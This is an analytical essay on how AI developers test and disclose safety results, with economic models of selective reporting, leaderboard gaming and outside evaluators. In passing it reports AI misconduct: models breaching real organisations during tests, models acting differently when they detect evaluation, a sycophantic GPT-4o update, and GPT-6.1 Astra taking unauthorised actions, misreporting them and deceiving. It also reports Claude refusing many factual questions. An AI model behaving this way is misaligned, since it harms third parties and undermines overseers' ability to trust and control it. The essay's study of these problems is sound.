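
Simulations can also miss rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 90% chance of containing no example of it.

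Outsiders also lack the private records that the method works best with. As a substitute, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of cases, which is above chance but not accurate enough to settle a release decision.

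OpenAI was studying its own models. Its researchers chose the categories and the baselines, an OpenAI model graded the replies, and nobody outside the company can repeat the work on the same conversations. Registering the forecasts helps, because they are then harder to adjust quietly after the results come in. The sample also left out business customers, people who had not agreed to share their data, and any conversation with an attached file, such as a photograph of a prescription.

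### Learning from release

Some faults appear only when people use the system. A deployment test examines how a system behaves when real people use it or when it acts on real systems. An early example in machine ethics is Delphi, which Ai2 put online in October 2021. Users typed in a situation, and Delphi gave a moral verdict such as "it's wrong" or "it's okay". Its makers had trained it on 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations, and in tests before release, people agreed with up to 92.1% of its answers.

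Within days, members of the public had found that Delphi rated genocide as acceptable if it made everybody happy, and rated being a white man as more morally acceptable than being a black woman. Ai2 revised the system in response.

Delphi's 92.1% score may have been accurate for the test questions. It implied about 79 bad answers in every 1,000, but it did not show whether those would be debatable verdicts on etiquette or an endorsement of mass murder. The public also asked different questions. Many people were trying to make Delphi give bad answers, so the answers they shared show what kinds of mistakes it could make, but not how often an ordinary user would have seen one.

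Delphi could only give opinions, which limited the damage. Releasing the medicine assistant in the same way would expose patients to whatever its tests had missed. In 2017 the philosophers David Danks and Alex John London proposed a more cautious approach for autonomous systems, modelled on the approval of new drugs. They argued that fixed technical standards are a poor fit because how the systems behave depends heavily on where people use them. Under their proposal, a system would start in simulations and other controlled settings, move to limited use under close supervision, and be approved for more situations as evidence accumulated. Monitoring would continue after approval, as it does for drugs.

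The first patients might use the medicine assistant in hospital, where a nurse sees every message. The next group could use it at home, with a nurse reviewing the day's conversations each evening. Patients would use it without daily review only after that.

The size of each step affects how many people a hidden fault can reach. Suppose one stage has n uses without a failure and the next has k times as many. At the highest failure rate that the rule of three leaves open, 3/n, the expected number of failures in the next stage is:

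(3/n) × kn = 3k

This doesn't depend on n. A stage ten times larger than the last could bring up to 30 failures even if there were none before, while doubling the number of uses at each stage limits this to 6. The developer can reduce failures further by stopping at the first one, but only if someone notices it quickly. A nurse who reads the conversations each evening might notice a missed report the same day. Without that review, the mistake might go unnoticed until the patient reaches hospital.

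The calculation is valid only if each stage resembles the one before. When patients move from hospital to home, they may hide their tablets in a drawer or write to the assistant at three in the morning. A clean record in hospital is weak evidence of how the assistant will handle those cases, so the first home stage should be small even if the hospital stage was large.

### Patients as test subjects

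One ethical objection to testing AI systems by releasing them is that this uses the public as test subjects. People who join a drug trial learn about the risks, agree to take them, and can leave. Someone who downloads an assistant may not know that the developer is still finding out whether it is safe. Bystanders have even less choice, since a pedestrian can't opt out of sharing the road with an experimental car. The people who bear the risk may also gain little, while the company gets data and sales.

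The main reply to the objection that a staged release experiments on users is that an ordinary release does too. If tests before release can't rule out rare or context-dependent failures, the first million users of any new system are helping to discover them. In a staged release, developers expose fewer people at first, watch them more closely and can stop more easily. On this view, the objection applies more strongly to releasing a system to everyone at once.

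The reply seems right as a comparison between two ways of releasing a system, but it doesn't show that a developer may release it at all. That depends on whether the developer has first used the cheaper and safer sources of evidence, and whether the likely benefit to patients justifies the remaining risk. The reply also holds only if the early stages actually include safeguards. The clinic can ask patients for consent, tell them how to reach a nurse, and agree in advance which failures would end the trial. If it does none of this, the trial differs from an ordinary release only in having fewer customers. Nobody can ask pedestrians individually for consent, so a public authority would have to decide for them.

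### Harm done by tests

Tests can hurt people who were never supposed to be involved. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and the incidents went back to April. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

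None of those organisations had agreed to take part in a test. The incident also shows that a test can cause harm even when it takes place before release. Testing for dangerous abilities means having a model do things that would cause damage outside the test, so a mistake in the set-up can turn a successful test into a real attack.

Evaluation awareness could make it worse when a model mistakes a real system for a simulation. If the model behaves badly in simulations because it detects that nothing there has consequences, it may do the same on the real system. Testers often remove the clues that would help it tell the two apart, because they want their tests to be more realistic.

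The developer of the medicine assistant faces a smaller version of this problem. Connecting the assistant to a pharmacy's live system would make a test realistic, but one wrong message could cancel a real patient's prescription. A copy of the system that cannot send real orders is safer, provided someone checks before the test that it is disconnected from the live system. The copy also needs plausible names, delays and occasional errors, because the assistant may behave differently if it recognises that the system is a copy.

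## Why a developer may test too little and report selectively

The developer of the medicine assistant pays for its tests, chooses which ones to run and usually decides who sees the results. Finding a fault can cost the developer far more than the test itself, because the developer then has to repair the assistant and delay its release. Economists have studied for decades when sellers look for faults in their products and when they tell buyers about them, and their models are simple enough to apply to the assistant.

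### Deciding whether to look

Suppose the assistant has a particular fault with probability q, and a test costing c will find the fault if it is there. The repair and delay then cost F. Without the test, the fault does harm H after release. The developer bears a share s of that harm, for example through compensation and lost customers.

Finding the fault saves the developer sH and costs F, so the developer gains from testing if:

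q(sH − F) > c

Patients and their families bear the rest of the harm. Society as a whole gains from the test if:

q(H − F) > c

To illustrate with invented numbers, let q = 0.08 and s = 0.2, and let H = 100, F = 10 and c = 2 in millions of dollars. The left side is 0.08 × (20 − 10) = 0.8 for the developer and 0.08 × (100 − 10) = 7.2 for society. Since the test costs 2, the developer skips it, although society would have gained 5.2. The test would pay for itself only if the developer bore more than 35% of the harm.

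Making the test cheaper may not help. If the developer bore only 5% of the harm, a fault would cost the developer 5 if it went undiscovered and 10 if it were discovered. The developer would then prefer not to know, even if the test were free.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. If the assistant fails to report that a patient fainted, her family may never learn that it should have. If she dies, they will probably blame her heart, and the developer will bear none of the harm. Harm from advice to double her dose would be easier to trace, because the message would still be on her phone.

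A developer can be right to skip a test, because a delay also keeps a useful assistant from patients. If this loss raised society's cost of repair and delay from 10 to 80, the test would be worth only 1.6 to society, less than it costs.

### Choosing which results to publish

A developer who does test may get mixed results. Suppose the assistant has the fault, and each of ten test suites independently misses it 20% of the time. The probability that all ten detect it is 0.8^10, or about 11%. The developer therefore has about an 89% chance of getting at least one pass, which it could publish without making a false statement.

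A clinic that sees the pass should ask how many suites the developer ran. Suppose the clinic thought beforehand that the assistant had an 8% chance of having the fault, and that a sound assistant always passes. If the developer ran one suite and the assistant passed, the chance of a fault falls to:

(0.08 × 0.2) / (0.08 × 0.2 + 0.92) = 1.7%

If the developer ran ten and would have published any pass, the calculation becomes:

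(0.08 × 0.89) / (0.08 × 0.89 + 0.92) = 7.2%

The published pass is then almost no evidence that the assistant is sound, but a clinic that assumes the developer ran only one suite will underestimate the risk by a factor of about four. If the developer published all ten results, the clinic could easily tell a faulty assistant from a sound one, because a faulty one would fail about eight of the ten suites.

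In practice, test suites often leave out the same cases. The more these gaps overlap, the further the developer's chance of a pass falls from 89% towards 20%. Selective reporting then matters less, but publishing every result also helps less, because ten suites that all leave out fainting will all miss the same fault.

A developer can mislead the clinic without anyone intending to. An engineer who believes in the assistant may look for mistakes in the test suites it failed and accept the ones it passed without checking. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) also cites research on dishonesty in groups whose members share a reward, and notes that a model's release or a rise in the company's value could be such a reward.

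The developer can also influence the result by choosing the kind of test. According to the economics paper *Test Design*, when sellers choose what information to provide, simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate the market. A clinic cannot tell from a pass certificate whether the assistant barely met the standard or met it easily.

Buyers can allow for selective reporting if they know how much the seller has left out. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who has N pieces of data about a product and a buyer who has time for only k of them. The salesman reports the k most favourable, and the buyer, expecting this, assumes the rest are no better than the worst one reported. A clinic that sees the two best of ten results can reason the same way only if it knows there were ten results in total.

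### Why silence should look bad

The developer could also publish nothing, but two papers from 1981 argue that this should fail to hide a bad result. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may withhold it but may not lie. If the seller says nothing about the number, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said that there were at least three. By the same reasoning, buyers should take "at least six" to mean exactly six.

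Test results should come out in the same way. Suppose the assistant's quality is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and clinics pay in proportion to the quality they expect. If nobody publishes, clinics expect 0.5, so developers with results above 0.5 gain by publishing them. The average among those who remain silent then falls to 0.25, so everyone above 0.25 publishes too, and the average falls again. In the end only a developer with the worst possible result has nothing to gain from publishing, and clinics infer that any developer who stays silent has that result. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom proved a similar result for his salesman when the buyer has time to examine all the data.

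Grossman concluded that if disclosure costs nothing, the law does not need to require it. He urged readers to treat this with "extreme caution", because the result fails when disclosure is costly. He also made an exception that is especially relevant to moral conduct: a duty to disclose can help when a product might have so many different defects that a buyer has no idea what to ask. A clinic, for example, may never think to ask how the assistant responds to fainting, and if it does not ask, it cannot infer anything from the developer's silence.

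Competition can also stop the unravelling. The economists Hotz and Xiao show that a firm may keep its quality secret even when disclosure is free, because easier comparison between products lets buyers push prices down. The maker of an excellent medicine assistant might therefore not want clinics to be able to compare it with its rival. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) argues that unravelling is often incomplete in practice, since sellers can delay bad news, bury it or make it hard to understand. Its examples from AI include suppliers who advertise favourable benchmarks and say less about safety risks.

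### When silence is safe

Milgrom pointed out that his result assumes the buyer can check a statement such as "I have reported everything I know", which a clinic usually can't do. If a developer publishes nothing about fainting, it may be withholding a bad result, or nobody may have run the test.

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) models this kind of uncertainty to explain why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change the share price but not future earnings. In the model, a manager sometimes has nothing to disclose. Investors who hear nothing therefore cannot tell whether the manager is hiding bad news, so they don't assume the worst.

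In *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information*, Golding (1982) worked out how much a seller can hide when quality tests are sometimes inconclusive. He observed that firms are usually caught when they exaggerate their quality but rarely when they falsely claim not to know it. His calculation also works when it is uncertain whether the developer ran a test at all.

Let p be the probability that there was no test. A developer with a result publishes it if it is above some threshold t and withholds it otherwise. A silent developer is then one of two kinds. With probability p, there was no test, and the expected quality is 1/2. With probability (1 − p)t, there was a test with a result below t, and the expected quality is t/2. The average quality behind silence is therefore:

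[p × 1/2 + (1 − p)t × t/2] / [p + (1 − p)t]

At the threshold, the developer gains nothing by choosing either course, so this average must equal t. With p = 0.5, the equation simplifies as follows:

(1 + t²) / (2 + 2t) = t

t² + 2t − 1 = 0

t = √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41

Developers withhold every result below 0.41. A developer whose assistant scored 0.1 can therefore sell it as if it had scored 0.41, even though clinics know that developers withhold low results. This hurts developers who never tested, because clinics treat their assistants as slightly worse than average.

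For other values of p, the threshold is √p / (1 + √p):

| Chance that there was no test | Results withheld | Share of silent developers who are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 0.41 | 29% |
| 10% | Below 0.24 | 68% |
| 1% | Below 0.09 | 90% |
| 0% | None | – |

Even if there is only a 1% chance that a developer ran no test, the worst 9% of developers who tested can hide their results. But as testing becomes more common, a developer who reports nothing looks more suspicious, so fewer can hide bad results this way. Clinics therefore benefit from knowing that a developer ran a test, even before they learn the result.

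### How a duty to publish can reduce testing

Requiring developers to publish every result they have would stop them from hiding results, but it could also stop them from testing. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) concludes that a seller will test and disclose the results if disclosure is voluntary, but may decline to do so if it is mandatory.

The example with p = 0.5 suggests why. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to test an assistant for the first time and cannot change it afterwards. Without a duty to publish, the developer can expect a price of 0.41 by staying silent. A test has a 59% chance of a result that would bring a higher price, by 0.29 on average, so testing raises the expected price by about 0.17. The developer loses nothing from a bad result, because it can still stay silent.

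If developers must disclose their test results, silence means that there was no test, and buyers value the system at the average of 0.5. A test would sometimes raise the price and sometimes lower it, but the expected price would stay at 0.5. Even a very small testing cost would therefore make the developer lose money on average, so the duty to disclose removes the financial reason to test, and bad results go undiscovered.

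Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, accept that a duty to publish is better once firms have information about product risks, because consumers can use that information. But firms acquire more of it when they may withhold bad results, and this could outweigh the advantage of the duty. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2017), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, found that stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also discourages firms from looking for information, so the best policy may tolerate some selective reporting.

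Secrecy can even lead to too much testing. Golding found that firms in his model never test too little and may test too much. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) describes a related result by Henry, in which researchers who work in secret do extra research to overcome suspicion that they report selectively.

Golding's finding differs from the first example, in which the developer skipped a worthwhile test, because different people bear the harm. In Golding's model, buyers bear the consequences of poor quality and pay less when they expect it, so a good result raises the seller's price even if knowing the quality does little for society. In the first example, most of the harm fell on patients who had no say in the price, so the developer had too little reason to test. An AI system that drafts a company's own reports is closer to Golding's case, and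 the medicine assistant is closer to the first example.

Lawmakers could avoid the problem by requiring developers to run the test as well as publish the results. Golding calculates that compulsory testing can raise product quality, but whether it is worthwhile depends on how much quality improves and how much the tests cost. Someone also has to specify the test, which is easier for a ladder's strength than for an assistant's treatment of patients who have fainted.

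Proposals to place outside evaluators inside AI companies face the same trade-off. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that publishing little or nothing may make developers more willing to host evaluators, while leaving the public unable to judge what they found. Under one option it describes, developers could ask for sensitive information to be removed, but evaluators would have the final say over the report. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed similar limits, under which a company could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

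Making companies publish their internal test results might reduce the pressure to optimise for scores, or it might only change how they present themselves. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes a computer simulation that could examine this question, but the paper does not run it.

### What gives a developer reason to test

The first example may understate developers' incentive to test. Engineers need to find faults in order to improve the assistant, and faults found after release can be expensive to repair. Suppose the fault would certainly come to light after release and cost the developer a further 20 in emergency repairs. Finding it early saves that 20 too, so the left side becomes 0.08 × (20 + 20 − 10) = 2.4, and the test is worth its cost of 2.

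This argument is strongest for faults that users notice. If the assistant crashes or misreads the names of drugs, clinics will complain within days, so the developer has a strong reason to find the problem first. The developer has much less reason to look for the missed report about fainting, which nobody may ever connect with the assistant. Avoiding complaints is also a reason to test, but it isn't a reason to publish the results.

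Large customers can add to the pressure. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes business customers who bear some of the costs of unsafe AI and so will pay more for a safer model, which gives the provider a reason to invest in safety. It finds that competition among these customers generally increases that investment. If clinics bore another 30% of the harm and reduced the price they would pay by the full cost of it, the developer's share would rise from 20% to 50%, and the test would be worth 3.2. This works only if clinics can recognise a safer assistant, which selective reporting makes harder.

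A developer with many products can also gain from a reputation for honesty. In the example where half of all products go untested, an honest developer would be silent about 50% of its products, while one that hid bad results would be silent about 71%. Clinics could notice the difference over a long series of releases, but not if a company has only one medicine assistant. Golding doubts that reputation would bring complete disclosure, because a developer that buyers trust has the most to gain from occasionally hiding a bad result.

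Legal liability can raise the developer's share further, but its effect depends on the rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product does, however careful it was. If it paid for all the harm, s would be 1, and the test would be worth 7.2 to the developer, the same as to society. Polinsky and Shavell find that firms under strict liability don't mind revealing what they know about risks, so compulsory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect. Liability has less effect on a company with few assets. If the developer could pay only 30 before going bankrupt, the test would be worth only 1.6 to it, however much a court could order it to pay.

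Under negligence law, a company pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, and a record that it knew about a fault can help prove that failure. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* warns that a review may create such a record by showing that the company knew of a possible harm and did not respond. A company might therefore prefer not to commission one. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes published legal advice that warns companies about putting dangers in writing, and argues that companies will tend to suppress such records unless they have a duty to keep them. If companies have that duty and outsiders scrutinize the records, the companies have a reason to act on the dangers recorded.

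Lawmakers can also make it safer for companies to look for violations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes safe harbours, which reduce the penalties for companies that discover violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them. But if a safe harbour also reduced what a company pays for harm, the company would have less reason to prevent that harm.

Competition between developers can work against all of this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a company which delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one. Suppose the delay in the first example costs the developer another 15 in lost sales, so that F rises from 10 to 25:

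| Change to the first example | Value of the test to the developer, before its cost of 2 |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.8 |
| Finding the fault early saves 20 in later repairs | 2.4 |
| Clinics' concerns raise the developer's share to 50% | 3.2 |
| The developer pays for all the harm | 7.2 |
| Delay costs 15 in sales to a rival | −0.4 |

In the last case, the developer would refuse even a free test. Society loses much less from the delay than the developer does, because the rival gains most of the sales the developer loses. Even with the race, the test would still be worth 6 to the developer if it had to pay for all the harm. But the race raises the share of the harm the developer must pay for before testing becomes profitable, from 35% to 50%.

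If both companies delayed, neither would lose sales to the other, so each might accept a rule that it would not follow alone. Such a rule is hard to keep when neither company can see what the other is doing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms race while sharing the risk of a disaster. In the model, racing can continue forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and the firms find it harder to hold back when their capabilities are hidden. Two makers of medicine assistants would find an agreement to test for longer similarly hard to keep, because each could announce the extra tests and quietly run fewer.

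## What the record shows about developers' testing, and what changes it

Some of the clearest evidence of selective reporting comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks AI models. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site calculates each model's score from its wins and losses, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. A high score attracts press coverage and customers, so companies care a lot about which version of a model is ranked.

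### Many entries, one published score

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these contests and found that some companies had privately tested several unnamed versions of a model, then published a score for only one. In a three-month period shortly before the release of Llama 4, Meta had 27 private versions on the site and Google had 10.

Entering more versions raises the published score even if all are equally good. The researchers entered two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about ±20 points, so chance can easily produce a 17-point gap. A company that enters both copies can publish the higher score. The higher of two identical copies' scores is 0.56 standard errors too high on average, and the highest of 27 is about 2 standard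 errors too high. The standard error here was about 11 points, which would mean a gain of about 6 points from two copies and a little over 20 from 27.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the site's operator, LMArena, estimates a smaller gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and adds that it disappears as new visitors vote on the released model. The two estimates are compatible because σ shrinks as votes accumulate. Singh and colleagues also simulated much larger gains, reporting about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. LMArena objects that these numbers depend on a spread of scores that the researchers chose themselves. The objection is fair, and the simulation can't show how much any company actually gained.

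New votes remove the luck, but a company can also gain by choosing among versions that really differ. Two versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them, though chance may explain part of that gap too. LMArena thinks it is useful for companies to find out which version people prefer, but that version may be good mainly at pleasing the site's visitors. Llama 4's high ranking in April 2025 belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, not to the one it released.

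Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models in LMArena's rankings, and LMArena depends on people trusting those rankings. LMArena says that its rules on private testing have been public since March 2024 and that any company may enter as many versions as the site can handle. It has promised to mark some scores as provisional until enough new votes arrive. The programmer Simon Willison complained that LMArena didn't address the unpublished scores in its first replies. Those scores would help people judge how well a company's models usually do.

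Votes on the site measure what visitors like, not moral conduct. But the developer of the medicine assistant could also train 27 versions, test each for missed reports, and publish only the best result. A clinic would then need either all 27 results or a new test of the version it is buying.

### What developers' reports leave out

Developers can also report selectively by leaving out a whole subject. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared developers' release-time reports on 186 models with 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. They looked for evaluations of seven subjects, including bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups, and privacy. A report scored 0 on a subject if it contained no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a result with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail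 to interpret the result.

Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' averaged 2.64. Part of this gap probably comes from how the researchers collected the reports. They found outside studies by searching for each subject, so they included a study of bias because it had evaluated bias. They included a developer's report because the developer had released a model, and scored it 0 on every subject it left out. The gap therefore shows that developers often leave subjects out, but not that outsiders are three times as thorough when both test the same thing.

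Comparing each developer with its own past avoids this problem. Meta's reports on its early Llama models described tests for bias in detail, while the report on its most recent release mentioned them only vaguely. Google and Anthropic showed similar declines. The average for all developers fell from 1.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025, but rose to 0.66 the next quarter.

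The researchers also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said that developers often run evaluations only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator. Another said that companies leave out environmental costs because they don't want to look bad. Sensitive content was the best-reported subject, which one interviewee attributed to companies' fear for their reputation. One would expect this pattern if developers test mainly for faults that customers will notice and trace back to them.

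Ten interviews are too few to show how common these motives are. The scores measure how much detail a report contains, not how good the tests were. The study also left out joint tests with bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, because those tests mostly concern dangers like biological weapons. A developer that concentrated on those dangers would therefore look more secretive in this study than it was.

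### A release that passed its tests

A developer can also receive an accurate warning and give it too little weight. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

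OpenAI had changed several parts of the training at once. One change rewarded the model for the kind of answers that users gave a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the part of the training that had limited sycophancy.

Automated tests of the update's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests that informed release decisions measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules discouraged it and its researchers were already studying related problems. OpenAI chose to release the update because of the users' response, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

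The trial with users could hardly have caught the fault, because it measured whether people liked the model's answers, and the training had already pushed the model towards answers that people like. If the medicine assistant praised a patient's decision to stop taking her heart tablets, she might well give it a thumbs-up, and the developer would count the conversation as a success. The testers' unease was the only evidence that didn't depend on users' approval, and it was the hardest to put into numbers.

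The account suggests that good numbers and the wish to release an improvement can lead a developer to override a doubt that nobody has measured. A duty to publish results would not have corrected this bias, because nothing in the account suggests that OpenAI hid a bad one. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the measurements look good.

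### Unfavourable results that developers published

Seventeen months later OpenAI appears to have kept that promise. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company said on 28 September 2026 it would not release the model in October as planned. In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra had done things users had not authorised, without checking with them first, and had sometimes described its own actions inaccurately. It was also more deceptive than the previous model.

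Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the new model was less likely to stop trying when a task became difficult, an improvement that customers would pay for. OpenAI therefore gave up something valuable, at least for a time, because of its own test results.

Developers have published other results that made them look bad. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic released results from testing each other's models. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much too willing to help simulated users with harmful requests, and OpenAI reported that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. Each company had a reason to look for its rival's faults and agreed to let the other publish what it found. Anthropic's disclosure that its models had broken into three organisations during tests was also damaging to the company.

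These cases show that developers sometimes look for faults and sometimes disclose them. They fit the economic argument that a developer looks harder for faults when it is likely to suffer for the harm they cause. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after a summer in which its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and reached an Australian health database. Another incident would have been easy to trace to OpenAI and very damaging to the company, unlike a missed report about fainting.

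Outsiders also know little about what OpenAI found. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but that the original report did not identify them. Outsiders can't tell how much worse the results were, or whether an earlier model with similar results went on sale.

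The same problem affects the whole record, because outsiders see only what somebody disclosed, leaked or found by chance. Suppose internal tests find a serious fault in ten models. Three developers cancel the release and announce it, two release the model anyway and the fault later becomes public, and five release the model anyway and no outsider finds out. Outsiders would know of five cases, and the developer would have behaved well in 60% of them, although the true figure is 30%. Known cases could also make developers look worse than they are, since a developer that finds a fault and repairs it before release may leave no public trace. Counting known cases can't show how often developers act on bad results, so it makes sense to ask which arrangements would make honest testing more likely.

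### An experiment with pollution auditors

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides unusually good evidence on this question, though it concerned factories. Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured the plants' emissions three times a year and reported to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, but auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not serve a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for inaccurate reports.

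Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that this system produced very unreliable reports. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), less than the cost of taking the measurements. Many reported readings fell just below the legal limit. According to a summary of the research by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a dangerous air pollutant, when 59% did.

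The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year trial with 473 plants in two industrial regions. They picked half of the plants at random and made four changes to the way auditors worked there:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
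- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of each auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers' readings.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the limit. The changes reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

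The plants also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. These plants risked the most from an accurate report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They have some weaker evidence that the accuracy payments helped on their own. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

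### What carries over to AI

Third-party evaluators, who work outside the company, have the same conflict of interest if the developer chooses and pays them. Those who want to be hired again have a reason to be lenient. The Gujarat results suggest that taking away the developer's power to choose and pay evaluators matters more than finding more principled ones. Developers could pay fixed fees into a common fund, and a public body could assign the evaluators.

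A second team could also catch falsified results by rerunning a random fifth of the evaluator's tests on the same version of the medicine assistant. An evaluator who had falsified ten results would have about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of escaping detection. The developer would have to keep the tested version available, and the second team would have to compare failure rates rather than single answers, because a language model's answers vary from run to run.

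Other features of the Gujarat system are harder to copy. The law there set numerical limits for named pollutants, so everyone knew what to measure. No such list exists for moral conduct, and repeating an evaluator's tests can't reveal a fault that none of them covers. An AI model may also recognise a test and change its behaviour. A factory can't do this, although its managers can run it more cleanly on the day of an announced visit.

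Evaluators are also scarce. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, says that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and that the lack of technical standards makes their methods inconsistent. Random assignment would still help, because even if only three organisations were qualified, a developer could not always pick the most lenient. Steady funding would also give new organisations a reason to train people.

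The most important difference may be that Gujarat had a regulator that could fine a plant or shut it down. Honest reports reduced pollution because plants expected the regulator to act on them. An honest report on an AI system will have less effect if nobody has the power or inclination to act on it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same pledge for OpenAI. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had started work. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety decisions because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It wants outsiders to see the unpublished information and publish their conclusions.

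Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access:

| Level | Access | Publication | Example |
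|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | – |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | As for level 2 | METR |

Evaluators at the upper two levels may publicly disagree with a redaction, as long as they don't reveal what it covers. This should make it harder for Anthropic to remove a finding just because it is embarrassing. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, so the terms also appear better than those the companies first wanted.

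An evaluator on these terms also means that Anthropic no longer decides alone whether anyone looks for a fault, and METR's staff gain nothing from a quick release. But Anthropic still chooses its evaluators. It says that they should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but another remains because METR's work depends on access that Anthropic gave voluntarily and could presumably withdraw. The plants in the Gujarat experiment could not dismiss their auditors. Anthropic could come closer to that arrangement by granting access for a fixed term and agreeing to explain publicly any decision to end it early.

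OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors, which include METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings. But he argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presents them as fulfilling a weaker commitment, the White House accord.

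Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, which would limit what evaluators can learn from them. METR has proposed that companies allow private interviews with employees and publicly disclose what evaluators were not able to see.

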